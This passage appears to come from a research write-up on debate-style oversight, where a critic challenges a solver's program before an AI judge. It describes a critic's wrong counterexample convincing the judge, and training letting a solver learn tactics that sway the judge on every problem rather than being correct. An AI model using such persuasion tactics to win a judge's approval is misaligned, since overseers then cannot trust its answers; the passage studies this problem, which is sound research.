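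In a weak criticism, the critic put the correct value at 6 and concluded that the program was right by accident. The judge then gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. In a strong criticism, the critic put the value at 4 and said the program was refuted, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program does fail on the input the strong critic chose, as the critic concluded, but both the critic's value and the program's were wrong. A judge who had done the calculation would have noticed the critic's error, but this judge had to answer with a single word and no working. Selection could therefore reward a counterexample that merely looked decisive just as well as a correct one.

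The finding that an ordinary critic is enough seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, where a fixed critic did no better than none. They concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. The most likely explanation is the difference between selection and training. Selection only chooses among solutions the model already produces for a single problem, whereas training runs over thousands of attempts, so the model can learn a tactic that sways the judge on every problem. They have some evidence that such tactics spread easily, since rewards from the AI judge carried over from training problems to new ones much better than rewards for true answers did. This may be because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

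A fixed critic can't adapt to unfamiliar tactics, but selection on single problems may never produce such tactics. Arcadia's researchers name this as a limit of their method, and add that a stronger critic may matter only once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one. Their critics also had no private reasoning, and often raised several false objections before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. Training Alice against a fixed Bob and against a learning Bob, with the same problems and word limit, would show how much the critic's improvement contributes.
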